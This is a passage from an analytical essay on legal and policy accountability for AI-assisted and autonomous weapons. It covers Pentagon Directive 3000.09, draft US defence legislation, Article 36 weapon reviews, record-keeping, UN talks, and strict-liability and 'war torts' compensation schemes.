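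This phrase is a weak basis for blaming anyone. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that ten seconds allowed too little judgement when the Pentagon has never said how many seconds would be enough. The directive's narrower requirements are more useful. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, and relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. Each service must certify that its operators have trained to use the system with appropriate care. If the convoy drones showed a military icon with no indication of uncertainty, investigators could ask who accepted that display and who certified the pilot.

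The directive also defines "failure" broadly enough to include faulty human-machine interaction and enemy hacking, so a service that tests only the sensors has not done everything the directive requires. This broad definition makes it harder to dismiss the convoy attack as the pilot's own mistake, or to treat the hacked robot in the platoon case as pure bad luck.

An autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that tests were realistic, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that somebody is monitoring for changes that could make it fail. Their signatures would let investigators identify who approved the weapon.

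The convoy drones would probably not need this review. Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when software finds, identifies and ranks the possible ones. Some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt from senior review, and these seem to include Patriot, whose crew shot down the British Tornado. The directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system, and Maven is arguably such software.

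The directive therefore applies its strictest review to machines that act alone, although machines that influence a person's decision can be just as dangerous.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text seems to have appeared by early December.

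The new version may well be looser. One stated aim of the memorandum is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a January strategy memo, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). But an update could also close gaps, and Just Security recommends one that would clarify how the definitions apply to AI used in planning.

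A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow recommendations from decision-support systems. He also asked whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The second question was a good one because specialists in civilian harm reportedly never assessed the school in Minab.

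A looser directive would make attacks more dangerous and people harder to blame. Disciplinary bodies often judge carelessness by comparing what somebody did with what the rules required. If the Pentagon removes a required test, an officer who skips it has broken no rule, even though skipping it endangers civilians as much as before. The Pentagon can make such a change without a vote in Congress, which is a good reason to put the basic requirements into law.

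### The Senate's draft and what became of it

The US Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act on 10 June. The draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, but also required systems that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senator Mark Kelly had sought to guarantee human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

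The draft explained this responsibility in more detail than the directive explains judgement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene in or end an attack. The system would need fail-safes that allow manual control and would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it. It would also have to record its target-selection data and logic. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

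These provisions fit the conditions for blame quite well. The monitoring data would help a court decide what the pilot knew, and the means of stopping an attack would help it decide whether the pilot had a real alternative. The court could use the records to check both without relying on the pilot's memory.

The fail-safe is the least convincing requirement. A related Senate bill, S. 4682, calls for manual control when an enemy jams or deceives an autonomous system, where this suits the system's design. But the jamming itself may prevent the operator from reaching the machine. A better fail-safe for a jammed drone would be to break off the attack and fly home. The directive already takes a similar approach by requiring a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to stop or request more human input.

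According to Liang, the committee's text largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require reviews before prototyping and before fielding, each valid for three years. It might not close the Maven gap. It would cover AI capabilities as well as weapons, but its exceptions include systems that are not weapon systems, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven is still excluded.

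The bill's risk levels have a similar weakness. A weapon is in the higher level if its failure would endanger human life. Other AI is in the higher level only if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect its mission. A system that recommends attacking a school could kill many children without severely affecting its mission. Legislators should make danger to civilians a test for both weapons and other AI.

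The House draft was shorter and left more to the Pentagon, but two of its provisions were useful. It would require procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force, according to Basumallik and colleagues. It would also extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change", Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. If Congress had combined the House's extension to planning with the Senate's record-keeping requirements, the rules would have covered most of what happened before the convoy attack.

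The Senate did not debate its own version in July. A motion to begin debate needed 60 votes, and on 14 July it failed with 50 senators in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July. House and Senate negotiators then agreed a compromise, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text on 8 December. The June provisions are not law, and they may have changed during the negotiations.

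Even a strong law would need people to enforce it. The Senate draft relied on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Testing the team as well as the machine

Suppose the drones misread one civilian convoy in fifty as military. If pilots catch half of these mistakes, the team will wrongly attack one civilian convoy in a hundred. If a ten-second limit reduces the share they catch to one in ten, the team will wrongly attack 1.8 in a hundred, almost twice as many. A test of the drones alone would not detect this increase, because the drones' own error rate stays the same.

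The air force should test whole teams, with ordinary crews, the real display and only as much time as they will have in combat. Some tests should include drone errors, because a pilot who trains only with correct reports comes to think that checking them is a waste of time. Testers should also let pilots redirect the drones, since some errors may occur only after several exchanges between pilot and drones.

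Such tests would show a court what a normal pilot manages to notice, which is a much fairer standard than what seems obvious to a judge replaying the video. They would also show what the commander knew. If tests had found that crews caught hardly any errors in ten seconds, a commander who kept the ten-second limit could not plausibly rely on the pilot as a safeguard.

The directive partly achieves this by requiring officials to verify, before fielding, that the displays, training and procedures have been shown to allow appropriate judgement. It would be better to require a figure, such as the share of planted errors that crews catch. Armed forces could keep the figure secret from an enemy and still give it to the people who authorise the system.

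### Does a retrained model need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This rule binds Australia and Britain. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

In an Article 36 review, lawyers usually consider how a state expects to use a weapon, so a weapon that passes can still kill civilians unlawfully. The review matters for responsibility because the lawyers can attach conditions to their approval. If they approved the drones only for open desert, the commander who sent them over a refugee road would have ignored a written limit. If nobody carried out a review, the state would have breached its own obligation, whatever the pilot believed.

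The Article does not mention software updates. Red Cross guidance from 2006 treats a modified weapon as new if the modification changes its function. Retraining can change a weapon's function without altering any physical part. In the earlier example, a software update raised the error rate fivefold, which could change a lawyer's view of whether the drones can distinguish civilians well enough.

US policy has a broader trigger. Services must arrange a legal review when they modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons that have already passed senior review need another senior review if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The Coons–Reed bill is less clear because it would treat a "substantially similar variant" as already verified, and a maker could easily describe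 a retrained model that way. If the model were updated monthly, one approval might cover 36 versions before it expired.

The Cove proposed a new legal review after every update. That is sensible for a targeting model that changes twice a year but hardly possible for jamming equipment that updates hourly. US medical regulators can approve in advance a plan that specifies which changes the maker of an AI medical device may make and how it must test them. As a compromise, military lawyers could likewise approve a range of changes and a maximum error rate, and require a new review for anything outside those limits.

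A change in how humans and machines are paired should also require a new review. Suppose the software stays the same, but the air force cuts the time for checking from three minutes to ten seconds and gives each pilot six drones instead of two. None of the directive's triggers for a new senior review expressly covers this, although its monitoring rules refer to changes in use. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the new arrangement is a new *method* of warfare under Article 36, but that argument is uncertain. National rules should therefore state plainly that a new display, a shorter time limit or a large cut in staff requires a review.

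The same argument would bring decision-support systems such as Maven under Article 36. A state that uses software to choose and approve targets in minutes has arguably adopted a new method of attack, though it might deny that the software is a weapon because it doesn't fire anything. The state's lawyers should examine the method before the first strike.

### Keeping moral decisions with people

Rules can also control which decisions a machine takes part in. Some engineers describe a team as a pattern that specifies who does each task and when. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa et al., 2020) applies this idea to moral decisions, using surgical robots and drone surveillance as examples. In the convoy case, the drones might fly, search and track, while the pilot decides whether the vehicles are a lawful target and whether the likely harm to civilians is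 acceptable.

Some manufacturers already divide tasks between weapon and operator in this way. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still has to decide whether to attack. The drones could perhaps do more without an operator, but the company and its customers choose not to allow this.

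The division is not sharp, because a factual label can settle a moral question. Once the drones report "military vehicle", the pilot has little left to decide. Designers could instead have the drones report what they detect, such as eleven vehicles, about sixty people and loads on the roofs, and flag anything they cannot identify. The pilot would then have to make the judgement that the rules reserve for people.

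Another design requires the pilot to record a view before seeing the machine's. This gives a court evidence of what the pilot thought independently and of what changed their mind. It may not change the outcome often, since participants in Holbrook's simulated drone experiment usually deferred to a robot that disagreed with them. It also takes time, so it is more practical for planned attacks than for a ship under fire.

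A decision reserved for a human can also disappear without anyone redesigning the weapon. Just Security points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, so an order given in the middle of a war could remove the human decision overnight. The directive addresses this by requiring approval for systems that have both modes and forbidding commanders to use weapons outside the approved limits. Any such order should be in writing and name the person who gave it.

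### Control before launch

If commanders exercise their judgement in advance, as Filler argues, responsibility can be clear without anyone watching the attack live. A court knows whom to question when a commander has chosen the area, the period and the type of target, and has signed to accept the risk. This may be clearer than in the convoy case, where a pilot, a commander and several drones all shaped the decision.

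A favourable example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. A commander who launches one knows what it looks for and can check whether any civilian radar is operating nearby. If the commander skips that check and the drone destroys an airport's radar, it is easy to say what the commander did wrong, even though no one watched the drone.

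Control exercised before launch weakens as the situation changes. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander is responsible if a resulting strike is unlawful. A tank driving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in twenty minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The commander approved an attack on a group of tanks in one place and knows very little about who lives in the rest of that circle.

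A commander's approval should therefore lapse when the facts it was based on change. The authorisation could state that the drones must abort if the formation breaks up, or after a certain time. If the commander set no such limit, investigators should examine that omission. If the commander set one and the software failed to apply it, they should investigate the testers and the maker.

Control before launch works less well for two-way teams. The convoy pilot redirected the drones during the flight, and no commander could have approved each of those exchanges in advance. Control before launch can still establish who chose the road and the time limit, but a court would need to examine what happened during the flight to judge the pilot.

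The Coons–Reed bill allows for both views. It would generally require people to monitor deployed weapons, but would exempt a weapon without continuous monitoring if the defence secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The exemption is fair in principle, since a distracted supervisor can make a weapon less safe or reliable. But the comparison needs unbiased data on both kinds of weapon, and the department that wants the weapon would be making the comparison.

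### When does a human approval become a formality?

A person's approval is a real check only if they have information besides the machine's conclusion, enough time to use it, and the power to refuse without being punished. If any of these is missing, the approval may still satisfy a rule that requires a human decision, but it will prevent very few mistakes.

Records of refusals provide a simple test of whether crews are checking targets. If one in fifty of the targets that the drones report is wrong, and a careful crew would catch half of these, the crew should refuse about one target in a hundred. The chance that it would approve 500 in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, less than one per cent. An air force that finds 500 approvals and no refusals should suspect that its crews are no longer checking, and it can find this out before anybody attacks a convoy.

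Refusals alone are easy to fake, because a crew could reject a few targets at random. Planted errors are a better test. Airport security managers insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An air force could plant errors in simulators, using recordings from recent missions. Planting them during real operations would be dangerous, because a crew that missed one might fire.

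Those who organised the work should bear most of the consequences of failing such a test. If almost every crew approves almost everything, the cause is probably the display, the training or the workload rather than one pilot's carelessness.

Rules could also remove the incentive to keep a human approval step that catches few errors. At present, a ten-second approval can help a weapon count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review. If tests show that crews catch almost none of the machine's errors in that time, officials should review the weapon as though it were autonomous. Senior officials would then have to sign for the risk that was nominally the pilot's.

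### What the records should contain

S. 4682 would require a system to keep its target-selection data, its decision logic and the operator's actions in enough detail for a review after an attack. Recording the operator's actions matters for teams because the drones' report may make no sense without the earlier commands. The following records would let reviewers answer most of the factual questions about the convoy.

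| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The software version and its settings | The expected error rate, and who chose the threshold for reporting military vehicles |
| Everything the display showed, with times | What the pilot could have known |
| The pilot's commands, overrides and refusals | How the pilot steered the search and whether they questioned the result |
| The time limit and the reason for it | Who decided how carefully the pilot could check |
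| A signed authorisation for the mission | Who accepted the area, the types of target and the known risks |
| Earlier errors and near misses | Who had received a warning |

"Decision logic" is the hardest of these to keep, because a neural network doesn't produce a readable chain of reasoning. But if the air force saves the inputs, settings and exact software version, engineers can often rerun the decision and see what would have changed it. A general explanation that the software writes afterwards would be much weaker evidence.

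The unit under investigation should not hold the only copy of the records. A sealed copy could go automatically to an inspector outside the chain of command when the drones land. Australia would also have to narrow its exemption from incident reporting during operations abroad, or no one might be required to hand the records over.

The incident repository would connect events that look minor on their own. Suppose four squadrons each send their drones past 25 civilian convoys, and the drones misread one in fifty. Each squadron has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.98²⁵). Together they have an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A shared repository would probably reveal a problem that most squadrons would have missed.

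The House also proposed an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme, according to a House Armed Services Committee summary. Under either version, people may hide their mistakes if a report can end their career. American civil aviation addresses this by generally not penalising pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation that caused no accident. A military repository could offer similar protection for honest reports of near misses, but not for deaths, deliberate violations or commanders who ignore the reports.

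Legislatures should receive some of this information too. Basumallik and colleagues describe three reporting duties that the US Congress has added since the 2024 defence act. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under the 2026 act, it must notify them within 30 days of waiving the directive's review, with an unclassified explanation of the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

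The last duty has a loophole, because the Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice if it extends the waiver. The Coons–Reed bill would go further for weapons without continuous monitoring. The Pentagon would have to notify the committees of the intended use, and any one committee could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

Notice to a legislature would show that an official told elected politicians about a risk and that they had a chance to object. Those politicians would then share some political responsibility for the deployment and could not credibly call the first accident a complete surprise. The notice would rarely help to convict anyone for a particular attack.

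### The talks at the UN

National rules bind only the states that adopt them, and an army that takes time to check its targets may fear an enemy that doesn't. States have discussed common rules since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding agreement by 2026, but states have not reached one.

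On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and that Russia had also resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so either country can block a treaty there.

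Many states want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to continue discussing these weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Not all of the 166 support a treaty, but those that do generally want to ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. The Red Cross would go further, and since 2021 has called for bans on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene.

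The states agree more about accountability than about control. In 2019 they endorsed the principles that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that weapons must operate within a responsible human chain of command. The experts' working draft of 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context. This wording combines "judgement", which the United States prefers, with the "control" that many other states want, but does not specify how much of either a commander needs.

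The principles would not help a court much with the convoy. They require someone to be responsible but do not specify who, or what records a state must keep to find out. A short list of duties would help more, such as logging each attack, reviewing retrained models and investigating reports of civilian deaths. The United States already accepts some of these duties in its directive, so states may find them easier to agree on than a ban.

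The draft's scope is a larger problem. The 2025 version described weapons that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention in those tasks. The convoy pilot approved the attack, and Maven only recommends targets, so neither case would clearly fall under such a rule. States could spend two years agreeing on how much control people must have over autonomous weapons and still have no common rule for systems that recommend targets to people.

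## Should the maker, the state or the machine pay without proof of fault?

Even if a government adopted all these controls, its forces would sometimes kill civilians when nobody had been careless, or when somebody had been but nobody could prove it. The refugees' families would need money for funerals, medical treatment and somewhere to live long before a court decided whom to blame. One solution is strict liability, under which a defendant must pay for harm without proof of intent or negligence. The defendant could be the company that made the drones, the state that used them or, on some proposals, the drones themselves.

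Paying victims is different from condemning a wrongdoer. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) considered a no-fault scheme in which victims would have to prove only that a weapon had harmed them. It concluded that the scheme would not amount to accountability, because victims are also entitled to see those responsible punished. This is a good reason to do more than compensate victims, but it does not justify withholding compensation, which a family can receive while investigators are still questioning the pilot.

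### Strict liability for manufacturers

Few people have sued the armed forces in Australia, so it is hard to predict how a court would treat a claim of military negligence. *Exploring manufacturer strict liability as regulation for autonomous military systems* (Walker-Munro, 2022) examined American and British law and proposed strict liability for manufacturers as the most suitable way for Australia to regulate these systems. One advantage of a claim against a company is that the company did not fight, so a court would not have to judge decisions made under fire. Another is that the families would not have to find out which engineer was careless.

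Even without having to prove fault, people suing the company would have to prove that its drones were defective and that the defect caused the deaths. Suppose the air force ordered drones that misread no more than one civilian convoy in fifty, and the company delivered exactly that. The drones could make a fatal mistake and still work as well as the contract required. The philosophers Simpson and Müller argue that some malfunctions in a robot's use of lethal force could be permissible, based on tolerance levels, which are the rates of failure that people accept from engineered products. If courts treated the contract's error rate as the tolerance level, the company would owe nothing for mistakes within it.

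The refugees never agreed to that rate. It would be fairer to ask whether a safer design was available, such as software that reported "unidentified vehicle" when its evidence was weak. But then the families and the company would argue about what a reasonable designer would have done, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

The defect may also depend on how people use the drones. A display that hides uncertainty might do little harm to a pilot who also has live video, but mislead one who has only the display. Product liability law can deal with part of this problem, because it treats inadequate warnings as defects and takes into account how people can be expected to use a product. A drone maker should expect pilots to trust a display that shows no uncertainty.

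### Do product liability statutes cover weapons?

The two countries that Walker-Munro compared use different tests for product liability. In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Companies are strictly liable for a product that departs from its intended design, but when the claim is about the design itself, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed. In Britain, the test under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is whether a product is as safe as people generally are entitled to expect. Australia's consumer law uses nearly the same test and expressly counts aircraft and software as goods. Neither statute expressly excludes weapons, but it is unclear what safety people are entitled to expect from a product designed to kill.

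The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It suits learning machines better than the older laws because it covers software and requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A company generally remains liable for a defect introduced by its own later update. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Navigating Liability in Autonomous Robots* observes that American law, by contrast, often fails to account for models that change after sale.

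It is not settled whether the directive covers military drones. *Liability for autonomous weapons*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, notes that the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. The directive has no such exemption, although it excludes some other things, such as nuclear accidents covered by international conventions. A court could infer that legislators meant the directive to cover weapons. But a manufacturer could reply that a drone sold directly to a defence ministry was never on the ordinary market, and a government could invoke the EU treaties' exception for essential security interests in arms production.

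Even a statute that covers the drones may not protect people abroad. In *Allen v Depuy* (2014), an English court held that the 1987 Act did not cover foreign patients with no connection to Europe who received faulty hip implants elsewhere. The convoy case differs because the company supplied the drones at home, but the court might apply the law of the country where the refugees died. Legislators who want strict liability to protect foreign civilians will have to say so in the statute.

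### Who controlled the design?

The U.S. Supreme Court changed the law on suing military contractors in April 2026. Winston Hencely, a U.S. soldier, was wounded in 2016 by a suicide bomber who worked for the contractor Fluor at a base in Afghanistan. He sued Fluor for negligence, accusing it of departing from the military's instructions. A lower court rejected the claim, but the Supreme Court allowed it to continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that federal interests in combat can block such a claim only where the contractor's conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own.

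The ruling did not abolish the protection *Boyle* gives equipment makers. FBT Gibbons' *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield*, a law firm's analysis, points out that *Boyle* concerned buying equipment rather than services, and protects a contractor only if the government directed the very thing the claimant challenges. The company would probably be protected if the air force had ordered a display that showed only military icons, but a claim would have a better chance if the company had chosen the training data by itself and left out buses. It is less clear whether courts would still dismiss a case like the one over the *Vincennes*, in which families sued the makers of the ship's defence system.

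The three dissenting justices in *Hencely* warned, according to the law firm Freshfields, that such cases could require courts to examine classified material and lawyers to cross-examine commanders. This would be especially likely with a human-machine team. The drone maker would naturally argue that the pilot sent the drones to the wrong place or ignored a warning. To test that defence, the court would have to examine the pilot's orders, even though the suit is against the company.

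### Prices, indemnities and withdrawal

Companies will try to pass the cost of strict liability on to their customers. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were expected to reconsider their pricing and approach to risk. Suppose a drone maker expects two mistaken attacks over the life of a hundred drones, each leading to $10 million in claims. The maker would add about $200,000 to the price of each drone, and the air force would pay it. The higher price could still do some good by making a safer competitor's drones cheaper by comparison.

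If a company cannot estimate the risk, it may refuse to sell. Small software firms would have the most reason to leave the market, because a single judgment could bankrupt them. In 1976, the US government urgently wanted a swine flu vaccine, but American manufacturers would not supply it without protection from lawsuits. Congress made the federal government the defendant in their place and let it recover money from a manufacturer that had been negligent.

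An indemnity, a promise to reimburse a company for damages it must pay, can also keep suppliers in the market. The Pentagon can already indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but a fully indemnified company has little financial reason to pay for tests such as a trial with a fleet of buses. A government should at least refuse to reimburse a company that hid test results or skipped an agreed test.

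Strict liability for manufacturers would reveal little about who deserves blame. A careful company and one that never tested its drones on civilian traffic would owe the same amount for the same defect, and either might settle before anyone examined its records.

### Two versions of "war torts"

The state would bear much of this cost anyway, so it may be simpler to make the state pay directly. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a narrow and a broad way of doing this through "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim a remedy.

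The narrow version comes from *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), which defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war that makes a state responsible. States would be strictly liable for the autonomous weapons they use, but Crootof suggests that negligence may be a better standard for other weapons that malfunction. In the broad version, from a later article with the same main title, Crootof (2022) proposes that states pay for acts of war that harm civilians, whether lawful or unlawful. The table applies both versions to four attacks.

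| Attack | Narrow version (2016) | Broad version (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous torpedo system mistakes a cruise ship for a warship | The state pays without proof of carelessness | The state pays |
| A pilot approves an attack on refugees whom drones have misidentified | The state probably pays only if someone was negligent | The state pays |
| Staff approve an attack on a school because software relied on an old record | The state probably pays only if someone was negligent | The state pays |
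| A lawful attack on a headquarters kills people living next door | The state pays nothing | The state pays |

Under the narrow version, the refugees' families would be worse off because a pilot had approved the attack, even if the pilot had no realistic way of checking the target. The state would also have a reason to keep a token human approval to avoid strict liability. A later student article, *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability*, would extend a limited form of strict liability to semi-autonomous weapons, which would remove most of this incentive.

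A second difficulty is that the narrow version still requires a violation, and an honest, reasonable mistake may not be one. Crootof (2022), in *The Case for War Torts*, notes that lawyers rarely apply the duty to take feasible precautions when they assess mistakes. She cites the US military's law of war manual, under which "mere poor military judgment" is not by itself a breach of that duty. The broad version avoids this problem because families would not need to prove a violation.

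It also avoids the hardest question about two-way influence. The families would not have to show whether the pilot misled the drones or the drones misled the pilot, because both act for the same state.

### Why strict liability, and not negligence?

Crootof argues that negligence would be almost impossible to prove against the people who designed, built or used an autonomous weapon. She also relies on a standard argument from the economics of accidents, that a negligence rule encourages people to take care, while strict liability also encourages them to consider how often a dangerous activity is worth doing.

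In the earlier example, drones misidentified four civilian convoys as military during a campaign, and a second look would have caught two of the errors. Under a negligence rule, an air force that took the second look could attack the other two convoys and owe nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for both attacks, which would give it a reason to consider whether to send drones over a refugee road at all.

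Crootof adds that strict liability would encourage states to protect their weapons against hacking. A state could owe less if it proved that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. This exception needs careful limits, because refugees may knowingly take a dangerous road when they have no other way out.

Strict liability for states has a precedent in space law. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay three million. The precedent is encouraging but limited, since falling satellites are rare and, unlike weapons, are not meant to cause damage.

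### Who could claim, and where?

The law of war already provides for compensation when a state violates it. *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* (Reisman 2013) criticises the procedure. After a war, the injured person's state normally has to bring the claim, whereas in human rights and investment law the injured person can do so. Crootof points out that states often give up these claims in peace treaties, and that a state that receives money may spend it on general reconstruction.

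Convicting a war criminal rarely helps victims financially. The International Criminal Court ordered Ahmad Al Mahdi, who helped destroy historic shrines in Timbuktu, to compensate the people he had harmed. He could not afford to, so the court's trust fund paid instead. By late 2022, 740 people had received money.

In 2016, Crootof suggested a special tribunal where independent officials, called "International Representative Plaintiffs", could sue states on behalf of injured people. These officials would help refugees whose own government had driven them out. In 2022, she described a claims commission that would work more like an insurer, and a mixed system modelled on the fund for victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Under the mixed system, claimants could either accept a fairly certain payment quickly or sue for a fuller account of what had happened. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof,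 2023) compares these options with victims' funds and domestic courts, and considers who should be able to claim, what they should have to prove and what defences a state should have.

A country could act without waiting for an international institution. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) propose in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that states compensate any civilian whom their military operations harm, whether or not the attack was lawful. They base the proposal on an American programme from the Second World War that still provides compensation when war injures or kills civilian contractors. At present, a technician who services the drones at a US base could qualify for payments after a rocket attack, while a refugee whom the same drones misidentified could not.

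The closest international development is the planned International Claims Commission for Ukraine. Crootof argued in 2022 that a commission limited to one war would leave less popular victims with nothing. Governments have since drawn up a convention to establish the commission, on which Just Security published an update in May 2026. The convention shows that states can design a system for mass claims when most of them agree on who should pay, but they would find it harder to design one under which they might themselves have to pay.

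### Objections to making states pay

The most fundamental objection is that harm in war is not always wrong. Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability*, argues that Crootof relies too heavily on peacetime law. In peacetime, people are generally not allowed to injure one another, so someone who keeps a dangerous dog or a reservoir may have to pay for the damage it causes. The law of war allows some attacks that foreseeably kill civilians, and it would contradict itself if it also treated those deaths as wrongful. Abraham would require reparation only for violations and would leave the right to claim it with states.

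Crootof proposes addressing this problem with two systems, one in which claimants try to prove fault and another that pays without considering it. Abraham accepts that this would ease the problem, and it seems to solve most of it, because a payment from the second system need not imply that anyone broke the law. But Abraham's own rule would leave the refugees dependent on their government even after an unlawful attack. In a later book, *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024), Abraham is more favourable to civilians and argues that the usual reasons for protecting states from wartime claims are inadequate.

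Strict liability could also change how the enemy behaves. Ronen's *Avoid or compensate?* warns that a rule close to strict liability would probably disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. For example, a force that hides among civilians would make every attack on it more expensive, so it might do so more often. A compensation system could respond by making both sides contribute if the defenders had used civilians as shields. Reducing the payment to the families instead would punish them for what the defenders did.

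It is uncertain how much the payments would change an attacker's behaviour. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that Britain awarded £32 million in more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan. The average was less than £5,000 a case, a negligible sum for a defence ministry. Abraham notes that Crootof herself doubts that war torts would directly make states more careful, and places more hope in the information that claims would produce. If families reported five mistaken attacks involving the same version of the drones' software, the air force could not easily treat each one as an isolated accident.

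Powerful states may refuse to take part. In 2016, only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them. Crootof replies that states might accept a tribunal that covered only a narrow subject. She also argues that after a sufficiently terrible accident with an autonomous weapon, the likely alternative to civil liability is wider criminal liability, which states would like even less. Her prediction looks doubtful after Minab, since no government has publicly charged anyone over that attack.

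### Can a state pay without admitting guilt?

Crootof distinguishes fault, which gives a state a reason to pay, from guilt, which deserves condemnation. She suggests that states avoid admitting responsibility partly because people call their mistakes war crimes. Soon after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States offered money to the victims' families but would not accept blame for what its accusers called an atrocity. A separate name for wrongs without guilt might make it easier for states to admit them.

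Recent practice supports part of this argument. Thompson and colleagues distinguish reparation, which a state owes for an unlawful act, from amends, which it can make after any harm to civilians. In 2026 the Dutch defence ministry revealed that it had formally apologised and offered money to people harmed when its aircraft bombed a university building in Mosul, Iraq, ten years earlier. The Pentagon, by contrast, often reported making few or no payments to civilians, even when it acknowledged harming them and Congress had provided millions of dollars. The best argument for giving victims a legal right to payment is that a voluntary system depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

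Payment without blame could help or hinder investigations. Pilots and engineers may speak more openly if compensation does not depend on finding one of them guilty. But a government could pay the families, declare the matter closed and never ask why the drones' test results went unread. A law on war torts should therefore state that accepting money does not end a criminal inquiry or prevent families from demanding the records.

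### Could the machine pay?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most advanced robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution, which concerned civilian robots, also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, with a registration number linking each robot to its fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personality in 2018, and the Parliament itself said in 2020 that AI systems did not need it.

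Supporters compare such a robot to a company, which has no body or feelings but can own money, make contracts and lose a lawsuit. If drones had the same status, the air force or the manufacturer could pay into a fund in the drones' name, and the refugees' families could claim from it without anyone having to decide whether the pilot, the programmer or the commander was at fault.

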